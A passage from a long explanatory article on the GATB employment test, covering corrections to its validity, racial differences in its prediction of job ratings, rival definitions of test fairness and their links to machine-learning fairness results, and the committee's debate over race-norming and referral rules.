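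Morris agreed that large corrections suit direct selection on a test, but he doubted that the two designs differ much in practice, because employers seldom hire on one score alone. He advised reporting several corrections side by side. The table shows them for an observed correlation of 0.25, the cognitive composite's average in the older studies, using the formulas above. The ratio of 0.88 comes from a 2014 analysis of GATB data by Christopher Berry and colleagues.

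| Assumed reliability of ratings | No range restriction | Ratio 0.88 | Ratio 0.77 | Ratio 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The committee's assumptions give the figure in the top left corner, and Hunter's give the one in the bottom right. Using Hunter's reliability instead of the committee's adds 0.04 or 0.05 to the estimated validity, while using Hunter's ratio for range restriction instead of assuming none adds 0.12 or 0.13. Most of the disagreement over corrections is therefore about who the applicants are.

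In 1994 Sackett and Daniel Ostgaard compared real applicant pools with the workforce as a whole and found that the standard deviation of applicants' scores was about 10 percent smaller on average. Both sides have cited this result. Salgado and Moscoso read it as strong support for Hunter's method because the difference is small. But allowing for it raises their ratio of 0.77 to about 0.86, close to Berry's figure, and with their reliability of 0.70 the older studies then yield a corrected correlation of about 0.34. For the newer studies, the same reliability and a ratio of 0.94 raise the observed correlation of 0.21 to about 0.27. The committee's estimate of 0.30 falls between the two, even though the committee assumed a reliability that was probably too high and, probably wrongly, no range restriction.

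Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied to their critics in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favor range corrections whenever the researcher has data on the applicant pool. They objected to corrections in pooled studies that do not record how the employer chose the workers. They argued that omitting the correction in those studies usually causes only a modest underestimate. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, also traced overestimates to using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools.

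More recent studies give a lower estimate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The mean observed correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16, which rose to 0.22 after correction for unreliable ratings and, in the studies of applicants, for range restriction. Together with the GATB's correlations of 0.25 in older GATB studies and 0.21 in newer ones, this looks like a long decline, and it makes the committee's unexplained drop harder to dismiss as the result of hurried research. But the comparison is loose because the recent studies cover different tests and a different mix of jobs. If employers now screen more heavily by education, that could also lower the correlations without any change in how much ability matters at work.

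Researchers still disagree. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, called the proposed rethinking premature and blamed the lower estimates on two debatable choices of method. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) accepts the revision and asks whether combinations of hiring methods can reach the validity researchers used to expect. In September 2025, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, including several of the earlier critics, again argued for continued use of the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. For the GATB as the Employment Service used it, an average near 0.3 remains the most defensible figure, and 0.5 requires assumptions that later measurements have not supported. That average combines all groups of workers, and the committee found that the test predicted performance less well for Black workers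 than for others.

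## Whether the test was fair to Black and white workers

The GATB's lower validity for Black workers does not by itself mean that the test was biased against them. Suppose one formula for predicting supervisors' ratings from test scores fits both groups, but Black workers' scores are closer together. The correlation between scores and ratings will be lower for Black workers, just as range restriction lowers it, although the formula favors neither group. A single formula can also be wrong for both groups when the validity is the same. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 in both groups, but at every score white workers' ratings average half a point higher. A single formula for everyone would predict ratings that are too high for Black workers and too low for white workers.

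Psychologists call it differential validity when the correlation between scores and ratings differs between groups, and differential prediction when the formula for predicting ratings from scores differs. Each formula is a regression line, the straight line that best fits the data. Its slope is the increase in the predicted rating for each extra point on the test, and its intercept is the predicted rating for a score of zero.

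### The committee's 72 studies

The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* compared the groups using 72 GATB studies, each with at least 50 Black workers and 50 nonminority (white) workers. Together the studies covered 6,290 Black workers and 11,923 white workers. Job performance was nearly always measured by a supervisor's rating. Before any correction, the average correlation between test scores and measured performance was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for white workers. At those values, if two workers of the same race score one standard deviation apart, the higher scorer will get the better rating about 53 percent of the time among Black workers and 55 percent among white workers. Men and women showed no such gap. In Family IV, for example, the service's researchers had found average validities of 0.24 for men and 0.25 for women.

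In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less. The committee found this troubling, but chance could explain much of it. The studies averaged 87 Black workers each, and in groups that small, sampling error would put about a quarter of the results below 0.05 even if the true correlation were 0.12 in every job.

The slopes of the two groups' lines differed significantly in only 2 of the 72 studies, fewer than chance alone would usually produce. But most of the studies were too small to detect a modest difference, and the slope was steeper for white workers in 47 of the 72. The committee concluded that white workers' ratings tended to rise slightly faster with their scores.

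The intercepts differed more often than the slopes. Of the 70 studies with no significant difference in slope, 26 had a significant difference in intercept, and the white workers' line was higher in 25 of those. White workers therefore tended to get better ratings than Black workers with the same test score. Across all 72 studies, the median difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation of ratings.

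In practice an office would use one formula for everyone, so the committee also fitted a single line to both groups. This line lies between the two separate ones, so its errors are smaller than the gap between them. For Black workers with average scores for their group, it predicted ratings that were too high by a median of 0.13 standard deviations. The error was 0.05 for those scoring one standard deviation lower and 0.18 for those scoring one standard deviation higher. On the earlier ten-point scale, where ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, these errors come to between 0.1 and 0.3 points. They are small, but they are overestimates, whereas the test was commonly suspected of underestimating Black workers.

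### Whether the differences are statistical artifacts

Range restriction might explain the gap in correlations. If an employer hires everyone above a single cutoff, and Black applicants score lower on average, the restriction will be stronger among its Black hires than its white hires. Roth, Le and colleagues checked this with real applicants in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*. Among people applying to be administrative assistants in a southern state, a cutoff that let through 80 percent of all applicants shrank the standard deviation of test scores to 75 percent of its original size for white applicants and 64 percent for Black applicants. They argued that this difference could account for the whole gap in employment studies, where a 2011 analysis had found correlations of 0.19 for white workers and 0.16 for Black workers.

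The narrower spread of Black workers' test scores can explain only a little of the gap between the two groups' correlations in the GATB studies, because the standard deviation of their scores was typically 90 percent as large as that of white workers' scores. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* says this might justify a 10 percent correction, which would raise the correlation for Black workers from 0.12 to only about 0.13.

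In 2010 Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, challenged the findings on both slopes and intercepts. They argued that most studies are too small to detect differences in slope, as the committee had also recognized, and that measurement error can create differences in intercept. Every test score contains some luck. People who score high for their group have had good luck on average, so their true ability is somewhat closer to the group's average than their scores suggest. Since the white average is higher, a white worker will tend to have slightly more ability than a Black worker with the same score, and so perform slightly better. The intercepts will then differ even if ability affects performance in the same way in both groups. In one of their examples, where ability and performance were related in the same way in both groups, a study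 of 1,500 people would still find a significant difference in intercept 46 percent of the time, when it should do so only 5 percent of the time.

For the GATB, however, measurement error would separate the two groups' regression lines by only 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations of ratings, compared with the committee's median of 0.235. This estimate assumes a correlation of 0.19, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups' scores, and a test reliability between 0.80 and 0.90. Employers also see only the scores, which partly reflect luck, so their predictions for Black applicants would be slightly too high whatever separated the lines. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, used a method that avoids the disputed significance test and still found that cognitive tests usually overpredicted Black workers' performance in both simple and complex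 jobs.

### Bias in supervisors' ratings

All of this evidence depends on how fairly supervisors rated the workers. If they rated Black workers lower than their work deserved, the regression line for Black workers would be too low, and a test that seemed to overpredict their performance might underpredict it. A rating bias of about a quarter of a standard deviation would explain the whole median difference in intercepts, and a larger one would reverse it.

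Ratings vary with the race of the person giving them. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, combined 74 studies that had white raters, 14 of which also had Black raters. White raters rated white workers higher, with a correlation of 0.183 between race and rating, and Black raters rated Black workers higher, with a correlation of 0.220. McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, convert these correlations to gaps of 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations. If raters of each race favored their own equally, the bias would be half the distance between the two results, or 0.41 standard deviations. That would be more than enough to turn the GATB's overprediction into underprediction.

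But Kraiger and Ford's results can't establish how large the bias was, or which raters were more accurate. Sixty of the studies had only white raters, so the two figures mostly come from different workers in different places. It is better to have Black and white raters judge the same people. *Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings* (1989) did this for some of the 8,642 soldiers it covered, and found that race had statistically significant effects but explained very little of the variation in ratings. *Rater-ratee race effects in performance ratings of managers* (Mount, Hazucha and colleagues, 1995) found that supervisors of both races favored managers of their own race. Black colleagues and subordinates did too, but white colleagues did not.

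Another approach is to compare ratings with objective records, as Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986) did for 53 samples of Black and white workers in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*. The correlation between race and performance was 0.21 on objective measures and 0.20 on ratings, with white workers scoring higher on both. The committee noted their conclusion that rater bias alone could not explain the gap in ratings.

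These averages are close, but the two kinds of objective measure differ from the ratings in opposite directions. On tests of job knowledge and training, the gap was 0.34, compared with 0.23 in the ratings. On direct measures of work, such as units produced, accidents and complaints, the gap was 0.16, compared with 0.22 in the ratings. The direct measures are the better check, because a job-knowledge test is more like the GATB than like a day's work, and their smaller gap means the ratings could be somewhat biased. But objective records can mislead too, since a worker's output depends partly on the equipment and shifts the supervisor assigns, and customers who complain may be prejudiced.

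Later reviews disagreed. A 2002 review by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, as described by McKay and McDaniel, found a gap of 0.30 standard deviations on ratings and 0.12 on objective measures. A 2003 review by Roth and others found the reverse for quantity of work, though from only eight samples. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1990) found that ratings followed measured work performance more closely for Black workers than for white workers, so the same rating may not mean the same thing for both. *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* (Stauffer and Buckley, 2005) reexamined the research that personnel psychologists cited as evidence of unbiased ratings and concluded that it pointed to bias large enough to matter.

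Rotundo and Sackett (1999) provide the most direct evidence on the GATB in *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction*, which uses Employment Service data from 1972 to 1987. They compared 17,020 white workers with up to 6,296 Black workers, first with white supervisors rating everyone and then with each worker rated by a supervisor of the same race. The second comparison cancels out bias if supervisors of both races favor workers of their own race to the same degree. The test did not underpredict Black workers' performance in either comparison.

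There is at least one counterexample. Gardner and Deadrick (2008), in *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures*, gave the GATB to 972 employees of a garment manufacturer and measured their performance objectively instead of using supervisors' ratings. Scores correlated more strongly with performance for Black workers, and a common cutoff would have underpredicted their performance. A study of one factory can't outweigh the service's data from many jobs, but it avoided supervisors' ratings, which were the weakest part of those data and probably contained some racial bias. The evidence that the GATB generally underpredicted Black workers' performance is still thin.

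Part of the gap between the lines may also have an innocent explanation, because workers with the same GATB score may differ in schooling or years on the job. Waldman and Avolio found in 1991 that Black workers in the GATB studies received lower ratings, but that most of the difference disappeared after accounting for ability, education and experience.

### Two definitions of fairness

So far, a test has counted as fair if people with the same score perform equally well on average, whatever their group. The psychologist Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave this idea its standard form in 1968, in a study of SAT scores and college grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) quote her definition in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*: a test is biased if predictions from the common regression line are consistently too high or too low for members of a group. A test without this bias has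 predictive fairness.

Performance fairness requires that people who do the job equally well have the same chance of selection, whatever their group. Richard Darlington described a version of it in 1971, and Nancy Cole proposed another in 1973. Cole's version applied only to people who would succeed in the job. The committee's version covered every level of performance, so people who did the job poorly should also have the same chance in every group.

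Employers and applicants have reason to prefer different definitions of fairness. An employer choosing among applicants knows their scores but not how well they will work, so it wants a given score to predict the same job performance for everyone. An applicant who would do the job well has reason to care about how likely the test is to screen out people like her.

### The carpenters

The committee illustrated the conflict with a GATB study of 136 working carpenters. The committee chose arbitrary cutoffs to divide test scores into pass and fail, and supervisors' ratings of the carpenters' work into good and poor.

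| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, good work | 60 | 11 | 71 |
| White, poor work | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Black, good work | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Black, poor work | 5 | 24 | 29 |

A test is predictively fair if Black and white workers with the same result are equally likely to do good work. Among the carpenters who passed, 87 percent of the white workers (60 of 69) and 62 percent of the Black workers (8 of 13) did good work. Among those who failed, the figures were 50 percent (11 of 22) and 25 percent (8 of 32). White carpenters were more likely to do good work than Black carpenters with the same result, so by this definition the test was unfair to white carpenters.

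Performance fairness compares people whose work was equally good. The test passed 85 percent of the good white carpenters (60 of 71) but 50 percent of the good Black carpenters (8 of 16). It also passed 45 percent of the poor white carpenters (9 of 20) but 17 percent of the poor Black carpenters (5 of 29). By this definition, the test was unfair to Black carpenters.

The example is more useful for showing how the arithmetic works than as evidence about the GATB. Only 13 Black carpenters passed, so a different rating for one of them would have changed the 62 percent by 8 points. All the figures also assume that the supervisors' ratings were accurate.

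Dividing scores into pass and fail also makes the test's predictions look more unfair than they are. About 76 percent of the white carpenters passed, against 29 percent of the Black carpenters, so the white carpenters who passed probably had higher scores on average than the Black carpenters who passed. They would then do better work as a group even if the same score predicted the same performance for both races. This could explain part of the difference between 87 and 62 percent, but probably not all of it.

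### Why an imperfect test cannot meet both definitions

A better cutoff or a less biased test could not satisfy both definitions. Among the carpenters, achieving performance fairness would have made the predictive unfairness worse. If the test had treated equally good workers alike, Black carpenters would have passed at the white rates of 85 percent for good workers and 45 percent for poor ones. About 13.5 of the 16 good Black carpenters would have passed, along with about 13 of the 29 poor ones. Good workers would then have made up only 51 percent of the Black carpenters who passed, compared with 87 percent of the white carpenters who passed.

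The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that does good work. It was 78 percent among the white carpenters and 36 percent among the Black carpenters. Even if passing is equally strong evidence of good work in both groups, the group with the higher base rate will have a larger share of good workers among those who pass. Only a perfectly accurate test would avoid this problem, because everyone who passed would be a good worker and everyone who failed would be a poor one.

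The conflict can also arise when a test has no predictive bias. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black workers take a test, and in both groups 80 percent of those who pass and 40 percent of those who fail are good workers. If 70 white workers and 30 Black workers pass, then 56 of the 68 good white workers pass, as do 24 of the 52 good Black workers. The test accepts 82 percent of the good white workers and 46 percent of the good Black workers, although those who pass are equally likely to be good workers in either group.

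For scores on a continuous scale, assume that scores and performance follow bell curves with the same spread in each group. Let r be the test's validity, the same in both groups, and measure the gaps between the groups' averages in standard deviations.

- Predictive fairness requires: performance gap = r × score gap
- Performance fairness requires: score gap = r × performance gap

Substituting the first equation into the second gives score gap = r² × score gap. This holds only if r is 1, meaning the test predicts performance perfectly, or if the score gap is zero, in which case the performance gap is also zero. The committee stated the general rule that both definitions hold only if the test predicts perfectly or if scores and performance have the same joint distribution in every group.

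With a validity of 0.3 and a score gap of one standard deviation, predictive fairness requires a performance gap of 0.3 standard deviations. With that performance gap, performance fairness allows a score gap of only 0.09. The actual gaps are much closer to what predictive fairness requires. McKay and McDaniel estimated the average gap in work performance at 0.27 standard deviations, and the gap in GATB scores was close to one standard deviation.

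Darlington had worked out the conflict in 1971, using correlations, and Hutchinson and Mitchell point out an odd consequence of his equations. For a given difference in performance between the groups, the lower a test's validity, the larger the difference in scores that Cleary's definition allows and the smaller the difference that performance fairness allows. A test that predicts performance poorly can therefore be fair under Cleary's definition while it rejects a large share of the able workers in the lower-scoring group.

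In the same year, Robert Thorndike proposed as a compromise that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number in that group who would succeed. Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody." Among the carpenters, 69 white workers passed for every 71 good ones, a ratio of 0.97, while 13 Black workers passed for every 16 good ones, a ratio of 0.81. The test looks much less unfair to Black carpenters by this measure than by the 85 and 50 percent, because the ratio lets poor workers who passed offset good workers who failed.

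### Seymour's objection and the committee's reply

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued for performance fairness before the committee in 1988. Seymour had analyzed GATB data for 47 jobs. If offices had referred people by test score, they would have turned away many more of the successful Black workers than of the successful white workers. They would also have referred a larger share of the low-rated white workers than of the low-rated Black workers. Seymour called this "an extreme degree of racial unfairness" and urged the service to stop using the VG-GATB system.

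He also claimed that tests systematically underpredict Black workers' performance and overpredict white workers' performance. The committee replied that he was wrong and had confused the two definitions. The pattern he described arises whenever an imperfect test is used on groups with different average scores, even if it predicts equally well for each. The committee added that such errors affect low scorers of every race. For example, a white carpenter who would do good work but scores badly is also turned away.

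However, the committee largely agreed with him about fairness. It asked whether it was fair for the lower-scoring group to suffer more from the test's errors and answered, "In the final analysis, we think not." It reasoned that a test's failings should not fall more heavily on groups that already suffer from past and present discrimination.

An employer could object that it cannot compare applicants by work they have not yet done. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success unequal probabilities of being hired. If scores were the only information and predicted equally well for everyone, by Guion's standard it would be unfair to prefer a Black applicant to a white applicant with a slightly higher score. But at a validity of 0.3, a slightly higher score hardly changes the probability of success, so the preference would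 greatly change who gets referred with little effect on the employer's results. The committee's case is therefore stronger when the test predicts less well. The conflict led the committee to consider adjusting the scores by group.

### The same conflict in machine learning

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. ProPublica had compared people with the same outcome, as Seymour did, while Northpointe had compared people with the same label, as Cleary's followers would.

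Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that one led to the other. In the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Applied to hiring, with a pass as the positive result, Chouldechova's equation is:

share of poor workers who pass = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × share of good workers who pass

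Here p is the base rate of good workers and v is the share of good workers among those who pass. Suppose v is 87 percent for both Black and white carpenters, and the test passes 85 percent of good workers in each group. The equation then gives a pass rate for poor workers of 45 percent among white carpenters and 7 percent among Black carpenters. Two groups with different base rates cannot have both the same v and the same error rates unless no poor worker passes.

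Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that represent probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70 percent should turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: positive cases, such as good workers, should have the same average score in both groups.
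- Balance for the negative class: negative cases, such as poor workers, should also have the same average score in both groups.

The three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Suppose that in both groups good workers have an average score of x and poor workers an average score of y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If the groups have different base rates, the same x and y must satisfy this equation for two values of p. That happens only when x is 1 and y is 0, so every good worker scores 1 and every poor worker scores 0. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including an interviewer's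 judgment.

The terms in the two fields correspond closely, but not always exactly. The table follows the matches that Hutchinson and Mitchell and Chouldechova give.

| Idea in testing | What must be equal across groups | Term in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive fairness (Cleary, 1968) | Average performance at each score | Calibration, or sufficiency |
| Robert Linn's criterion (1973) | Share of good workers among those who pass | Predictive parity |
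| Performance fairness, at every level of performance | Distribution of scores among people who perform equally well | Separation; for pass or fail decisions, equalized odds or error rate balance |
| Performance fairness, for good workers only (Cole, 1973) | Share of good workers who pass | Equality of opportunity |

Cleary's definition concerns average performance along a straight line, while sufficiency concerns the whole distribution of outcomes at each score. The two are equivalent if scores and performance jointly follow a bell curve. Kleinberg's calibration is stricter than Chouldechova's because the score itself must be the correct probability. A GATB score of 110 is not a probability, so the test could be predictively fair without being calibrated in that stricter sense. The balance conditions are weaker than the committee's performance fairness because they compare only average scores.

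The exceptions also differ, because the committee required identical distributions of scores and performance, while Kleinberg and his colleagues required only equal base rates. Their theorem is about whether any scores could satisfy the conditions. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score always does, though such scores would be useless to an employer. An existing test can still fail both definitions when base rates are equal. Job applicants, unlike defendants, have more to fear from false negatives than from false positives, since a false positive gets an applicant a referral but can deprive a defendant of his freedom.

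Psychologists had found the central conflict about 45 years before the dispute over COMPAS. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe a burst of research on mathematical definitions of fairness between 1966 and 1976, which stopped soon after a leading journal devoted an issue to the subject. The definitions conflicted, and researchers could not choose between them on mathematical grounds. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that judgments about whether a test is used fairly depend heavily on a person's values. In 2001 Cole called the results of three decades of work disappointing because researchers had never agreed on how to decide whether a test is fair.

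## Adjusting scores by group and choosing a referral rule

The Employment Service had to rank its applicants even though psychologists disagreed about how to define fairness. If it had ranked them by score alone, few Black or Hispanic applicants would have reached the top of the list. So in the VG-GATB system, offices compared each applicant only with members of the same racial or ethnic group, a practice known as within-group scoring or race-norming. The committee had to decide whether the service should continue this practice.

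### From a raw score to a percentile

An office turned an applicant's aptitude scores into five job-family scores. It then looked up each score in a conversion table for the applicant's self-reported group (Black, Hispanic or "other," which was mostly white and Asian). In Job Family IV, which included bookkeepers and tellers, a score of 283 put a Black applicant at the 70th percentile. A white applicant needed 327, according to the National Academies committee's chapter on referral. The office ranked both applicants equally for referral, and the employer saw a 70 for each but was not told their group.

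The 44-point difference is about one standard deviation, which is the gap between the two norm groups' averages in that family. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a white applicant with 283 would have been at about the 32nd percentile. The invented applicant described earlier, with a Family IV score of 318, would have been at about the 63rd percentile in the "other" table and the 91st in the Black one.

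The adjustment was smaller for Hispanic applicants than for Black applicants. Gottfredson's 1994 critique of the practice, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, gives the conversions for Job Family I, which covers machine setup and precision work. In that family, a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for Black applicants, the 62nd for Hispanic applicants and the 38th for everyone else.

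### Four ways to order the list

The committee compared four referral rules:

- Raw-score order: the office refers the applicants with the highest unadjusted scores.
- Within-group order: the office refers the applicants with the highest percentiles within their own groups. If the groups' scores have the same spread, this is the same as adding the whole gap between the averages to every minority score.
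- Performance-based order: the office adds only enough to minority scores that people who would do the job equally well have the same average score, whatever their group.
- Minimum competency: the office sets a cutoff and refers people at random from everyone above it. The service had worked this way before the VG-GATB system.

The size of the performance-based adjustment follows from the test's validity. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations, and set both majority averages at zero. Let m be the gap in average scores, so the minority average is −m. If the test has validity r in both groups and predicts equally well for both, average minority performance is −rm. Within each group, someone whose performance is one standard deviation above the group's average will score, on average, r standard deviations above the group's average on the test. Among people whose performance is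 y, the average scores are therefore:

majority: ry

minority: −m + r(y + rm) = ry − (1 − r²)m

The two groups' average test scores differ by (1 − r²)m at every level of performance, and the rule adds this gap to each minority score. When r is 0.3 and m is 1, it adds 0.91 standard deviations, while within-group order adds 1. On an aptitude scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is 18.2 points instead of 20. If the validity, r, were 0.6, the rule would add 0.64 standard deviations, and with a perfect test it would add nothing.

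The two adjustments were therefore nearly the same for the GATB. The committee slightly preferred within-group order because an office could use it without knowing the test's validity for each job. But it thought the performance-based rule might be easier to defend in court, since the adjustment would shrink if the test improved. It also warned that overstating the test's validity under that rule would make the adjustment for minority applicants too small.

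### What each rule would do

To estimate the effects, the committee used the service's norm tables and the 72 studies that had separate data on Black and white workers to calculate two scenarios. In both, minority applicants make up 30 percent of the pool and score an average of 0.9 standard deviations lower than majority applicants, and the office refers 20 percent of majority applicants.

In the scenario without differential prediction, scores correlate at 0.20 with performance in each group, and the same score predicts the same performance in both. In the scenario with differential prediction, the correlation is 0.20 for the majority and 0.15 for the minority. A minority worker with the majority's average score performs 0.20 standard deviations worse than a majority worker with that score, and the spread of minority scores is only 90 percent of the spread of majority scores.

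| Rule | Correlation, no differential prediction | Minority applicants referred | Correlation, differential prediction | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-score order | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Within-group order | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Performance-based order | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

The correlations are for all applicants together. Raw scores predict performance slightly better in the whole pool than within either group because they also reflect the difference in average performance between the groups. Adjustment removes that information. The committee's text describes the 4 percent as one-seventh of the majority rate, but it is one-fifth. One-seventh roughly fits the 3 percent in the other scenario.

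Within-group order refers 18 percent instead of 20 under differential prediction because the service's norm tables assumed that the groups' scores were equally spread out. Adding the same amount to every minority score brings the averages together, but it leaves fewer minority applicants with very high scores. *Within-Group Norming and Other Forms of Score Adjustment in Preemployment Testing* (Sackett and Wilk, 1994) compares several adjustment methods. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, an outline of that paper, notes that bonus points can leave adverse impact for this reason. Here the remaining difference is small, since 18 percent is nine-tenths of 20.

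Under the minimum competency rule, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.13 at one cutoff the committee tried and 0.09 at the other, because the office ignored all differences among the people who passed. The rule doesn't take race into account, but it still produces unequal referral rates. If the cutoff were the majority's average score, half of majority applicants would pass, but only 18 percent of minority applicants would. If the office then referred 20 percent of all majority applicants, it would refer about 7 percent of all minority applicants.

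The committee considered the adverse impact of raw-score order "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance. The adjustments lower performance more when the employer is more selective. Under differential prediction, within-group order lowers the correlation by 0.05. This reduces average performance by about 0.05 standard deviations for an employer that takes the top third of applicants, and by about 0.10 for one that takes the top twentieth. The larger loss is about 0.15 points on the earlier ten-point rating scale. Without differential prediction, the losses are less than half as large.

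The committee called the loss trivial for an employer choosing one applicant in three. It thought the difference between the scenarios mattered in practice when an employer had 10 or 20 good candidates for each opening. But it was reluctant to rely on the less favorable scenario because the studies were small and supervisors' ratings might have been biased.

### The argument for adjustment

The committee's argument has four premises:

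1. The GATB predicts performance only modestly, so referral by score turns away many people who would do the job well.
2. Minority applicants score lower on average, so the test turns away more of them than of majority applicants who would do the job equally well.
3. It is unfair for the test's errors to fall more heavily on groups that already suffer the effects of past and present discrimination.
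4. Adjusting the scores removes most of this difference and costs little in expected performance.

It concluded that the service should continue to adjust scores for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. The service had a more practical reason for adjusting them. According to Gottfredson, it knew that adjustment would give up some of the test's benefit, but it expected that employers who wanted a racially balanced workforce would otherwise use selection methods that hurt productivity more. Gottfredson agreed that if an employer insists on racial parity in hiring, within-group scoring is the race-conscious method that reduces validity least.

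Critics said the committee had understated the GATB's validity by overestimating the reliability of ratings and refusing to correct for range restriction. But a higher validity would not have changed the conclusion much. At 0.5, the validity the service claimed, the performance-based adjustment would still be three-quarters of the gap in scores.

Gottfredson also objected that the committee treated everyone above an arbitrary line as an equally good worker, when the white workers among them tended to outperform the Black workers. This criticism is fair for the carpenter example, which divided workers into good and poor. It does not affect the formula (1 − r²)m, because the formula compares people at exactly the same level of performance.

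The objection to the third premise is harder to answer. The committee said that the unequal burden of errors gave "scientific grounds" for adjustment. Gottfredson replied that this disguised a political decision as a technical one, since white applicants could use the same data to support a complaint under predictive fairness. Statistics can show which applicants bear the errors, but someone who thinks referral should depend only on predicted performance could accept all the committee's calculations and still reject adjustment. The committee partly conceded this when it wrote that psychometrics alone could not settle how to use the test fairly.

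Another objection was that adjusting scores helps the wrong people. The committee was concerned about able applicants with low scores, but the office would adjust the scores of every Black and Hispanic applicant, and those who already scored fairly high would be the most likely to gain a referral. Able applicants near the bottom of the list, Black or white, would still not be referred. Adjustment makes error rates more equal between groups, but it doesn't identify the individuals whose scores misrepresent their ability.

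Adjusting scores by group also lets through more people who will do the job poorly. Gottfredson simulated an adjustment for the carpenters that raised the pass rate of good Black workers to about that of good white workers. The number of good Black carpenters who passed rose from 8 to 14, but the number of poor performers among them rose from 5 to 17.

The carpenters are an extreme case, however, because the share of workers with good ratings differed so much between the two groups. McKay and McDaniel found an average gap in work performance of 0.27 standard deviations. With that gap, about 39 percent of Black workers would meet a standard that half of white workers met. Adjusting scores would still admit more poor performers, but far fewer for each additional good performer than among the carpenters.

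### Whose referrals change

The committee's scenarios hold the majority's referral rate at 20 percent under every rule, so they don't show how many referrals majority applicants would lose through adjustment. In practice an employer asks for a certain number of names. Suppose an office has 1,000 applicants, 300 of them from a minority, and refers 200. Under the assumptions without differential prediction, the office would refer about 182 majority and 18 minority applicants if it went by raw scores, and 140 and 60 if it went by within-group scores. About 42 majority applicants would lose a referral to minority applicants with lower raw scores.

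At a validity of 0.3, those 42 majority applicants would each have had a 58 to 60 percent chance of performing better than the majority average. The minority applicants who replaced them would each have a 49 to 58 percent chance. The employer would hardly notice the change, but 42 people would lose a chance at a job because of their group. Gottfredson complained that the committee left the interests of higher-scoring groups out of its analysis. This is true of the committee's tables, but the committee named the loss of referrals by white applicants as the main drawback of adjustment and proposed a way to avoid it.

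Under the committee's Combined Rules plan, an office would make two lists for each vacancy, one ranked by raw score and one by within-group score, and refer everyone who reached the top of either list. In the committee's example, an employer has two openings and wants to see four people, and ten applicants meet its requirements.

| Applicant | Percentile among all applicants | Percentile within minority group | Raw-score order | Within-group order | Combined Rules |
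|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 71 | – | Referred | Referred | Referred |
| 2, white | 65 | – | Referred | – | Referred |
| 3, white | 63 | – | Referred | – | Referred |
| 4, Black | 60 | 82 | Referred | Referred | Referred |
| 5, white | 58 | – | – | – | – |
| 6, white | 57 | – | – | – | – |
| 7, white | 54 | – | – | – | – |
| 8, Black | 51 | 73 | – | Referred | Referred |
| 9, Black | 48 | 70 | – | Referred | Referred |
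| 10, Black | 38 | 60 | – | – | – |

In raw-score order, three white applicants and one Black applicant get referrals. In within-group order, one white applicant and three Black applicants do. Under the combined plan, six people get referrals, including everyone who would get one under either rule. In the office with 1,000 applicants, about 242 people would get referrals under this plan instead of 200.

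No white applicant loses a referral under this plan, but each faces more competition. If the employer in the example chose at random, every applicant's chance of being hired would fall from one in two to one in three. An employer that hired the two highest scorers would take applicants 1 and 2, both white, so adverse impact could return at the hiring stage.

The committee liked that the plan left this choice with the employer. It noted a concern that the plan might be impractical for small offices, because staff and employers would have to deal with more people for each vacancy. In its central recommendations for the National Academies, it asked only that the service study whether the plan was feasible.

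### Problems with the norm groups

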